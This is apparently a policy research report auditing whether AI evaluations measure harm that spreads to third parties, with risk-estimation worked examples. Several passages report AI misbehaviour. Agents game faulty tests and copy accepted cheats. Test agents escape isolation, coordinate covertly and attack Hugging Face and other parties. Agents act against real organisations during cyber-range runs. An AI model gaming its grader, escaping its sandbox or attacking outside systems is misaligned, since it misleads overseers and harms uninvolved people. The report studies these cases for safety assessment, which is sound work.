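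Joint failures are too rare to measure this way. Even with AI, the ten operators in the example would all fail together only once in 2,000 years on average. Near misses are more common, so regulators could collect cases in which staff at several companies caught the same AI error in time. Researchers could give the AI systems of all ten operators the same simulated emergency and count how many recommend the same harmful action. A regulator could also switch off a shared model during a drill and see which operators can keep running without it.

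## Whether current AI tests measure harm that spreads

If a regulator switched off a shared AI model during a drill, the results could include harm to the operators' customers as well as to the operators. Most published tests of AI models are narrower and measure only what a model can do. A full test of harm that spreads would need five things:

- a second system, or a group of people, that could suffer harm and is separate from the system the AI attacks or runs;
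- a link through which the first failure can reach them;
- a measure of the harm there, such as lost output, money or deaths;
- a comparison with the same situation without the AI;
- a record of recovery over time.

For the invented power company, such a test might give 20 teams of hackers an AI model and 20 similar teams none. Each team attacks a simulated copy of the company's control system, which supplies a simulated water company. Suppose 2 of the 20 teams without the model succeed, and each time the water company loses the equivalent of 6 hours of normal output before it recovers. With the model, 6 teams succeed, and the loss each time is 10 hours. A test that ended with the break-in would measure only the success rate, which triples. The water company's expected loss per attempt rises fivefold, from 0.6 hours to 3 hours.

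### Hacking tasks

Capability tests usually end with the break-in, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of hacking tasks sorted by how long each would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, two newer models had already exceeded the trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

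Each of these tasks has a target but includes nobody who depends on it. The comparison with human experts is useful, but it only shows how long a person would need for the same task, not how often that person would attack or what the attack would cost. AISI warns that the results don't show how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems. In July, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a high score may not always reflect skill.

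### Cyber ranges and industrial control systems

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI reported results for two ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower is compatible with a true success rate from about 11 to 60 percent.

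Cooling Tower is the more relevant range for second-order harm, because an attack on a control system can stop a physical process that other people need. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed at it, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI's results include the share of attempts that completed each attack and the number of steps completed, but not the harm to anyone who relied on the cooling tower. If the tower cooled a data centre that a hospital used, a completed attack could cause anything from five minutes of higher temperatures to a month without patient records. The results also compare models with one another rather than with people working without AI.

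The ranges are easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with access to a small network, and AISI notes that they lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Defenders affect how harm spreads as well as the chance of a break-in, since they can disconnect damaged equipment or run a plant by hand. Without them, testers can't measure how quickly the victim would recover. AISI is developing ranges with active defences, which should make the success rates more realistic.

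The technology for a broader test already exists. Engineers train grid operators on ranges that connect control-room software to a simulation of the grid. The simulation could calculate how much demand each attack cut off. To measure second-order harm, its builders would have to add customers such as a water company and give each one realistic backup power.

### Uplift studies with human participants

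Uplift studies include the comparison that the ranges lack. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that uplift in AI evaluation most often means a change in what people can do. A study is therefore complete once it has measured its participants' performance.

An early cyber example is *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which tested Meta's Llama 3 405B model with 62 of the company's employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that expertise. Each participant spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the model as well. The researchers recorded how long participants took and how many of four phases they completed, from scouting a network to gaining higher privileges on it. Because everyone used the model second, practice could have made it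 look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less so.

Even a reliable result would need conversion before it could be used in a risk estimate. Suppose a model raised the chance of completing each phase from 50 to 60 percent. The chance of completing all four phases would rise from about 6 to 13 percent, roughly doubling the probability of a successful attack. The study would still not measure whom the attack harmed.

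*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) avoided the problem of practice by randomly assigning novices to two groups, one with access to language models and one with only the internet. They worked on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used computer-based tasks and had 10 participants from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 from science and technology. The laboratory study tracked learning over its eight weeks, but did not track how anyone recovered from harm.

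These studies reasonably stop short of measuring spread, because no ethical experiment could release a pathogen to see how far it spread. Epidemiologists can model the spread separately, but they can't tell from a participant's success at a laboratory task which outbreak to model. Connecting the two requires further assumptions.

### Cheating that spread from agent to agent

The most direct measurements of spread come from experiments in which AI agents could see one another's work. Vaid (2026) studied "reward hacking", which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to get around the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents that cheated typically wrote code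 that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether each submission had been accepted. These results are all for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but come from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
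| No teammates' work, but a sentence stating that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |

Other models varied widely in their behavior. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86 percent of GPT-4.1 agents and 58 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An operator that mixed models might therefore contain the spread of cheating better than one that ran hundreds of copies of the same model.

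Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without any labels. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat and 64 were planted to act honestly, which left 191 free to cheat or not. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings, the share was 12 percent at the end. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

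Some of this cheating was probably not copied. In the first round after the planted cheat, only the cheater's six neighbours could have seen it, and they make up at most 3 percent of the free agents, so most of the 11 percent must have started without an example. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests a reason. In it, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. All the agents in a network faced the same faulty test, so the cheating there seems to have come from both a common cause and a cascade. The team experiments are better evidence that seeing a cheat leads to cheating, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

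The spread also depended on the task. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater in any of 3,055 submissions. Vaid reports 20,111 agents, but that figure counts an agent again in each round. Without the repeats in the team and network experiments, the total is about 12,400, which is still very large for an experiment of this kind.

These experiments include a link between agents and follow its effects over time, but they measure copied behaviour rather than damage. Code that returns a wrong answer for one test might work on everything else, or fail the first time the water company uses it. Vaid compared agents that saw a cheat with agents that did not, but none of the experiments compared agents with human programmers, who also copy shortcuts that their colleagues get away with.

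The closest thing to a test of recovery is a test of possible remedies. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Starting a fresh agent worked better. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had seen an empty record.

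### Simulated markets

Two market experiments with language models include a comparison without AI, which Vaid's networks lack. The Federal Reserve study of herding compares the models with earlier results for human traders. But it measured only how often the models followed the crowd, not what a crash would cost people outside the market.

The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a full test. The applicants are separate from the employers who use the models, and the harm to them has a clear measure, the share who got no interview. The simulation compares the models with employers choosing at random, which is only a limited guide to hiring without AI because real employers don't choose that way. It ends with the rejections, so it can't show how long applicants stayed out of work. The harm came from many employers sharing the same judgement, and no employer's failure caused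 another's.

### What usage monitoring records

AI companies can also watch for real attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that SaferAI also used, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

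The score has three parts: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and "observed or potential impact". Guru and colleagues add the parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account can score highly before anybody has found a victim. If the parts had equal weight, an attacker with the maximum for the first two and nothing for impact would score 67. This is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but we can't conclude from an increase in the average score that harm has increased. Guru and colleagues also stress that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

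The strongest sign of a high-risk account was "lateral movement", in which an intruder moves from one computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral movement is a kind of spread, but it mostly increases direct harm because the computers usually belong to the same victim.

A company that monitors its own model can see what an attacker asks for, but not the harm that spreads to others, such as a cannery that closes because its haulier's computers are locked. The highest-scoring actor in the analysis broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but the analysis contains no figure for lost services. Anthropic's later misuse report counted victims beyond the first system, such as the roughly 200 customers of a hacked software provider, but not their losses.

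### Publicly funded and unpublished work

A full test of harm that spreads seems most likely to come from research on "systemic AI safety". AISI opened applications for grants of up to £200,000 for this research in October 2024 and announced 20 recipients the following April. If every recipient got the maximum, the grants would total £4 million. By February 2026, funding for AISI's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million. A project described as "systemic" may not measure spreading harm, since the word can also refer to effects on society in general.

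In the United States, the Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a testbed called Mjölnir for AI models that help run the grid. ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* reports that users can upload a model and subject it to attacks. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, reveal sensitive data or perform worse when part of it fails. These measurements describe the model itself, and the announcement contains no results and no mention of customers who might lose power.

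A utility could feed those measurements into a grid simulation. Other American national laboratories have built detailed infrastructure simulations for the government, so officials may already have combined them with such measurements without publishing the results. They would have good reason to keep the work secret, because a study showing which AI-assisted attacks spread furthest would also help attackers choose targets.

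### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, though no one at OpenAI intended it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, and they were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them. The benchmark scored agents on whether they retrieved a particular piece of data, so damage to an outside company could not affect the results.

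Three days after the last significant attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and had checked that the software it distributes was clean. Such tampering could cause second-order harm because many other organisations download and run files from Hugging Face. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

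The damage to Hugging Face counts as direct harm because the agents attacked it, even though it had no part in the test. Second-order harm would fall on its users, whom Hugging Face advised to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 users each spent ten minutes on this and their time was worth $60 an hour, it would cost them $1 million in total, but a loss of only $10 per user could go unrecorded.

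METR's investigation covered how the agents behaved and why, but not the extent of the compromise, whether the agents had used the same message board to hack other targets, or the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents had also accessed other third parties' environments. A complete count of the damage would have to include those organisations and their customers. METR estimates that its own AI use during the investigation cost about $400,000, but this figure doesn't measure harm to Hugging Face or anyone who relied on it.

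Hugging Face depended on AI to recover, and none of the tests discussed above includes this kind of dependence. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial language models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A victim without such a model might have recovered more slowly.

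AISI has disclosed an incident of its own. It was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs with seven models, when some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI was still investigating when it published its account. Both incidents are a reason for a broader test to simulate the second system instead of connecting the range to a real one.

### Whether consequences belong in a separate model

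Test designers could reply that an AI test should measure only the AI, and that separate models of society should estimate the consequences. This would save work. A developer with five AI models and three kinds of target would need five tests and three models of consequences, instead of 15 joint tests, one for each combination. The developer could also reuse the models of consequences when a new AI model came out.

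*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reaches a conclusion that a hacking benchmark could not have produced. It finds that attacks causing $100 billion of damage are a poor trigger for costly safeguards. An AI system that let less skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably pose worse risks elsewhere, and the leading states that may already be able to cause it are afraid of retaliation. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage seem much easier, so GovAI suggests that they may provide more useful thresholds.

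In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticized the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy for covering only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh argued that AI could also contribute to a catastrophe through a long chain of causes, and that several models could be dangerous together even if each was safe alone. One proposed remedy is a simulator of interacting models, but Kasirzadeh warned that its results might not carry over to the real world and that nobody should rely on it as the only safeguard.

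Testing an AI's ability to help with an attack can be separated from modeling the consequences only if the test produces the inputs the consequence model needs. To estimate the losses from a blackout, an assessor has to know how many substations the attacker disabled, how badly they were damaged, and whether the attacker could strike again during repairs. A result such as "completed in 3 of 10 attempts" contains none of this information. The separation also fails if the AI helps an attacker choose which substation to hit, because that choice changes the consequences too.

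Vaid's results are an even harder case because the failure spreads through the AI agents themselves. An assessor who tested the agents one at a time would put a cheating rate of 7 percent into a model of society, but the rate is 94 percent among agents that see a cheat accepted. More economic data would not correct that error. The reply is right that economists and epidemiologists can estimate financial losses and deaths better than AI companies can. But how a model chooses targets and how agents affect one another are properties of the AI, so measuring them requires testing the AI.

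### The audit's result

None of the tests and studies discussed above meets all five criteria, but one that does could exist in work the audit leaves out. The audit doesn't cover recent system cards (the documents companies publish with new models), simulations of grids and supply chains run with language-model agents, public databases of AI incidents, the results of AISI's grants, or unpublished work by companies or governments.

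| Evidence | Second system | Link | Harm there | Comparison without AI | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | No | No | No | Partly (human task times) | No |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Uplift studies | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Vaid's teams and networks | Partly (other agents) | Yes | No (copied behaviour only) | No | Partly (tests of remedies) |
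| Federal Reserve herding study | Partly (other traders) | Yes | No | Yes (human traders) | No |
| Hiring simulation | Yes (applicants) | Yes | Yes (no interviews) | Partly (random choice) | No |
| Account monitoring by Guru and colleagues | Not observed | Not observed | Partly (potential impact) | No | No |
| Hugging Face incident | Yes (users and partners) | Yes | Partly (assessment unfinished) | No | Partly (Hugging Face only) |
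| Mjölnir testbed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Recent system cards | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Grid and supply-chain simulations with language-model agents | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Incident databases | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
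| Results of systemic safety grants | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

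## Adding cascades to an AI risk estimate

No published test covers the whole path of harm from an AI model to the people who depend on its target, but an assessor can estimate each step separately and combine the results. In the simple case of the three-sector economy, once manufacturers have made up 60 percent of their lost production, each day of a 10 percent power cut causes $0.1 billion in direct losses and $0.5 billion in total losses, a cascade multiplier of 5.

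Suppose that without AI, attackers cause such a cut about twice a century, and engineers take three days to restore power. A new model raises the rate to three times a century. It also helps attackers wipe the backups engineers rely on, so restoring power takes four days.

| | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Length of outage | 3 days | 4 days | 1 day |
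| Direct loss per attack | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Total loss per attack | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected direct loss a year | $6 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| Expected total loss a year | $30 million | $60 million | $30 million |

An assessor who counted only the harm to the power company would report an added risk of $6 million a year instead of $30 million. Half of the $30 million comes from the extra attacks (0.01 × $1.5 billion) and half from the extra day (0.03 × $0.5 billion). A hacking test that recorded only whether attacks succeed would therefore miss half the added risk, even if the assessor then applied the right multiplier.

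### Replacing the figures with ranges

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that each one lies in the range below. The table combines AI's two effects into a single increase in expected outage days per year, from 0.06 to 0.12 in the example. The last column shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Added loss a year |
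|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year without AI | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 | $7.5–120 million |
| Increase in outage days due to AI | 33% | 100% | 300% | $10–90 million |
| Length of an outage without AI | 1.5 days | 3 days | 6 days | $15–60 million |
| Cascade multiplier | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | $15–60 million |

The multiplier is lowest if manufacturers recapture 90 percent of their lost production and highest if they recapture none. The number of attacks without AI still affects the estimate more than the multiplier does.

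A common objection to this kind of calculation is that multiplying uncertain figures makes the result useless. Multiplying all the low values gives $0.6 million a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives $1.4 billion. But every input would have to be wrong in the same direction to produce either result. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they combine like this:

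(ln F)² = (ln 4)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²

Here 4, 3, 2 and 2 are the factors by which each input could be too high or too low, and F is the factor for the result. F is about 7.5, so the 90 percent range for the added loss is $4 million to $230 million. The attack rate accounts for 47 percent of the sum on the right and the multiplier for 12 percent. Even if the multiplier were known exactly, the range would still be $4.5 million to $200 million.

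The errors may not be independent. If the estimates of the attack rate and the effect of AI were always wrong in the same direction, the range would widen to between $2 million and $430 million. Even with independent errors, the average added loss is about $64 million, more than twice the figure from multiplying the best guesses, because errors on the high side add more dollars than errors on the low side remove.

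The cascade is worth including even though little is known about the attack rate. An error in the attack rate could make the estimate too high or too low, while leaving out the cascade makes it too low at every value in the multiplier's range. The multiplier could also become the most important input if the assessor doubted the economic model. Estimates from Sprintson and Oughton's three models of the outages after Hurricane Ian differed by a factor of about 130, far more than the factor of 4 between the low and high multipliers here.

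In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise a related objection to estimating extreme catastrophes with a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors. Different routes to disaster have different causes, so they want separate evidence for every step. The calculation above is easier to defend because it covers one kind of attack on one economy, but an assessor couldn't reuse its multiplier for an engineered pandemic.

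### When direct harm ranks models correctly

The added total loss has two parts:

added total loss = M₁ × (D₁ − D₀) + (M₁ − M₀) × D₀

D₀ and D₁ are the expected yearly direct losses without and with the AI model, and M₀ and M₁ are the corresponding multipliers. If the model doesn't change the multiplier, the second part is zero, so we can rank any two models correctly by their direct losses.

A company still needs to adjust absolute limits for the multiplier. If total losses are 5 times direct losses, a limit of $10 million a year on total losses becomes $2 million a year on direct losses. The company can use one estimate of the multiplier for every model it tests against the same target.

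The extra day without power doesn't change the multiplier in the example, because direct and total losses both grow by a third. This holds only if factories can make up the fourth day's production as easily as the first three. Suppose customers wait three days for late goods and then buy elsewhere. The fourth day then costs $1 billion instead of $0.5 billion, which raises the total loss per attack to $2.5 billion and the multiplier to 6.25. The added risk is $45 million a year.

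A model can also add risk without adding any direct harm. Compare two models, both starting from 0.02 attacks a year and three-day outages. Model A raises the rate to 0.03 and changes nothing else. Model B makes attacks no more likely and no longer, but it helps attackers strike during the harvest, when factories already run around the clock and can't make up lost output:

| | Added direct loss a year | Multiplier | Added total loss a year |
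|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $3 million | 5 | $15 million |
| Model B | $0 | 10 | $30 million |

Judged by direct harm, Model B is harmless. Judged by total harm, it is twice as dangerous as Model A.

Simultaneous failures can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose there are ten regions like this one. One AI model adds 0.01 attacks a year in each region, at different times, which adds $30 million in direct loss and $150 million in total loss, a multiplier of 5. Another model finds a flaw in software that all ten power companies use, which adds a 0.8 percent yearly chance that all ten fail together. This adds only $24 million in direct loss. But if factories usually catch up by buying parts from other regions, and can't because those regions have also lost power, the multiplier is 10 and the total is $240 million.

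A developer that wants to rank its models by direct harm has to check whether any of them helps attackers choose targets, time attacks, delay repairs or hit many victims at once.

### The UK's reasonable worst cases

Governments already estimate spreading harm for other risks, though they treat probability in different ways. Britain publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition covers 95 risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without this rule, the government might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

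Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Officials convert this chance into a score from 1 to 5 and give a second score for impact, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), an economic cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds scores 3, one in the billions scores 4 and one in the tens of billions scores 5.

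These scales are coarse, but both AI and the cascade would raise the scores in the three-sector example. At 0.02 attacks a year, the chance of at least one in two years is 3.9 percent, which scores 3 for likelihood. At 0.03 it is 5.8 percent, which scores 4. The direct loss would score 3 for cost, and the total loss would score 4. But if another model quadrupled the rate from 0.03 to 0.12, the likelihood score would stay at 4, because that band runs from 5 to 25 percent.

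The register does trace some cascades, although Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* criticised an earlier edition for using the word "cascading" only twice. The register's 2025 scenario for a total failure of the electricity grid includes knock-on failures in telecommunications, water, sewage, fuel and gas. The grid could take up to seven days to restore, and critical services could take months. In 2026, the government raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to the highest score after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than expected. An official rating can therefore change substantially when analysts look beyond the first system.

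Two of the register's rules could still leave out second-order harm. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* counts only deaths "directly attributable" to the incident. On the register's scale for deaths, Hurricane Maria would score 3 using the early official count of 64 and 5 using the later estimate of 2,975 excess deaths.

Under the other rule, the government groups sensitive risks together and plots each group at its average score. The Record noted that the register rates cyberattacks on infrastructure, as a group, "moderate", but rates a total grid failure, which a cyberattack might cause, "catastrophic". Suppose a group contains nine attacks that would each cost £300 million and one that would cost £30 billion. Their average cost score is 3.2, but their average cost is about £3.3 billion, which would score 4.

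AI itself has no score in the register. The government treats it as one of 26 "chronic" risks, which it analyses separately because probabilities work less well for slow, systemic problems. But officials now have to show how chronic risks make sudden ones worse. An estimated increase from 0.02 to 0.03 attacks a year is the kind of evidence they would need.

### Stress tests with a second round

Central banks estimate how much the financial system would lose in a given crisis, without estimating how likely the crisis is. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) gives banks and investment firms a severe five-year global recession to work through. The Bank chose the severity to represent a rare and extreme "tail-risk outcome". The scenario is not a prediction (Milliken and Seers, 2026).

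The test has two rounds. In the first, each firm reports its losses and how it would respond. The Bank of England then tells firms how the others would behave and asks again. This reveals losses that no firm could have calculated alone.

For example, suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same kind of loan, and the recession lowers its price by 5 percent. Together they lose £500 million. Each plans to sell £100 million of loans to raise cash, assuming the price will hold. The Bank calculates that £1 billion of sales would push the price down another 2 percent. In the second round, the funds lose about £190 million more, for a total of £690 million, and some may decide to sell more.

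Infrastructure companies could run the same kind of test. In the first round, the water company, the hospital and the telephone company might each plan to hire emergency generators from the same supplier. In the second round, they would learn that the supplier has enough for only one of them. Computer services pose a similar problem. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that relying heavily on a few outside providers adds to firms' operational risk.

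The Bank of England plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate their response to simultaneous cyber incidents. Breeden's April letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), describes work on simulating AI agents that trade in financial markets, to learn when they might all act alike and make a crisis worse. An AI stress test would measure knock-on losses much better if it included a second round.

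A stress test doesn't include a probability for its scenario, so it can't produce an expected yearly loss. As with the Lloyd's scenarios, an assessor would have to estimate the attack rate separately.

### RAND's storylines

RAND, an American research organisation, chose not to make probabilities the main result of *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), its report for the Department of Homeland Security. The report compares AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND could estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once every 15,000 years, but it called the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence or rigorous modelling.

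Willis and colleagues argue that for several of these risks, no source could provide probabilities that deserve much confidence. They doubt that even structured surveys of experts would help with very new risks. A comparison of probabilities would also hide how different the processes are. They chose a "storyline" approach, which describes how a catastrophe might unfold and identifies which parts of the causal chain are better understood than others. In the three-sector example, such an analysis would show that the estimate of economic losses is based partly on national accounts, while the attack rate is close to a guess.

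This approach would suit cascades well, but Willis and colleagues assessed only direct effects, though they acknowledge that indirect effects also deserve attention. They also list no measures for responding to or recovering from an AI catastrophe, because they consider its pathways and outcomes too uncertain. Britain's government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of essential services. The British approach is more useful for a blackout, since a hospital needs diesel for its generators whether the cause was an AI-assisted attack or a storm. The caution of Willis and colleagues makes more sense for a permanent loss of human control over AI.

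### Losses without a stable average

Expected losses can also depend on events too rare to appear in any record. Suppose every successful attack costs at least $0.5 billion, and the chance that it costs more than x is (0.5 ÷ x)^α, with x in billions of dollars. This is a Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses with a "heavy tail" of rare, enormous events. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail:

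| α | Median loss | Average loss | Attacks that cost over $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.7 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.1 | $0.9 billion | $5.5 billion | 1 in 160 |
| 1 | $1 billion | Infinite | 1 in 100 |

The second row has the same average as the three-day outage in the example. If α were 1.1, a typical attack would cost hardly any more, but the average cost would almost quadruple. An assessor with records of ten attacks would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

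Real losses can't be infinite, so an assessor can set a maximum. With α at 1.1, the average is $2.6 billion if no attack can cost more than $100 billion, and $3.2 billion if the maximum is $1 trillion. Because the average depends on the maximum, the assessor should state it. An exceedance curve avoids relying on the average, although the last column of the table shows that the chance of a very large loss is uncertain too.

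A heavy tail makes it more important to check whether an AI model changes the size of attacks. If a model lowered α from 1.5 to 1.1 and left the number of attacks at 0.02 a year, the expected annual loss would rise from $30 million to $110 million.

### Counting the same loss twice

It is easy to double count when combining several models. The $1.5 billion in the example measures lost sales, which count some supplies twice. Measured as value added, the loss is about $0.44 billion a day instead of $0.5 billion, and AI adds about $27 million a year instead of $30 million. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the attack rate.

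Counting the same attack twice is a bigger danger. Britain's register lists both a cyberattack on water infrastructure and a general failure of water infrastructure, which a cyberattack could cause. Listing both is sensible for planning, but adding up the expected losses from both entries would count some attacks twice. An AI risk assessor who estimated separate losses for the power company, the water company and the hospital would make the same mistake if one attack on the power company stopped all three. To avoid this, the assessor should define each scenario by its first failure and record all later losses under it.

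### Whether a rough number is better than none

Precise figures can look more reliable than they are. A headline of "$30 million a year" would be misleading if the true figure could easily be $4 million or $230 million. RAND deals with this by not relying on probabilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue instead that sound risk management requires a number, even if it is a guess, because others can then criticise it and the company can update it. They reviewed five AI company frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025 and found that none provided for assigning any probabilities. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

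Collman and colleagues have the better argument for this example, as long as the assessor also publishes the range. A rating of "low" contains a guess too, but readers can't see it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of research on existential hazards, finds benefits and limitations in every technique, from opinion polls to fault trees, so an assessor who uses two or three will have a better idea of how far to trust the result.

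An assessor can sometimes avoid estimating how many attacks would happen without AI by converting a limit on losses into a limit on extra attacks. If each attack costs $1.5 billion in total, a company that tolerates $10 million of added loss a year can accept one extra attack every 150 years on average. As long as the model changes only the number of attacks, an expert then has to judge only whether it would cause more extra attacks than that.

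### Dividing the work

No single organisation has all the information for this estimate. A common approach in national security, described in FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), treats risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. This suggests a reasonable division of work:

- AI developers would measure how their models change the threat, including attackers' success rates, choice of targets and ability to delay repairs.
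- Infrastructure operators would report vulnerabilities, such as how long their generators last.
- Governments would estimate the consequences for everyone else, and how often attacks would happen without AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. That fits a shared approach, though the survey covered managing risks in general, not estimating losses.

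There are good reasons for governments to estimate the consequences. If every developer used its own multiplier, one might count the cannery's losses and another might not, and nobody could compare or add up their results. Developers also have a commercial interest in low estimates, as Collman and colleagues stress. Governments work slowly, but they wouldn't have to repeat this part for every new AI model.

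Secrecy is a harder problem, because the best estimates depend on infrastructure maps that would also help attackers. For an earlier Department of Homeland Security risk assessment, RAND published its method but kept the summaries of individual threats in a restricted volume. A government could similarly give developers a range of multipliers for each type of target, such as 2.5 to 10 for a regional power company, and keep the maps secret. Outsiders couldn't fully check those multipliers, so independent experts with security clearance would have to review them.

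### Four ways to report the result

An assessor can report the same attack in several forms:

| Form | Result for the three-sector economy | Treatment of probability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | $30 million of added loss a year | One attack rate for each case | Hides the uncertainty |
| Bounds | $6–60 million of added loss a year | The same attack rates | May be too wide for a decision |
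| Scenario set | $0.5 billion for one day, $1.5 billion for three, $14 billion for two weeks without recapture | None | Can't show which scenario deserves most attention |
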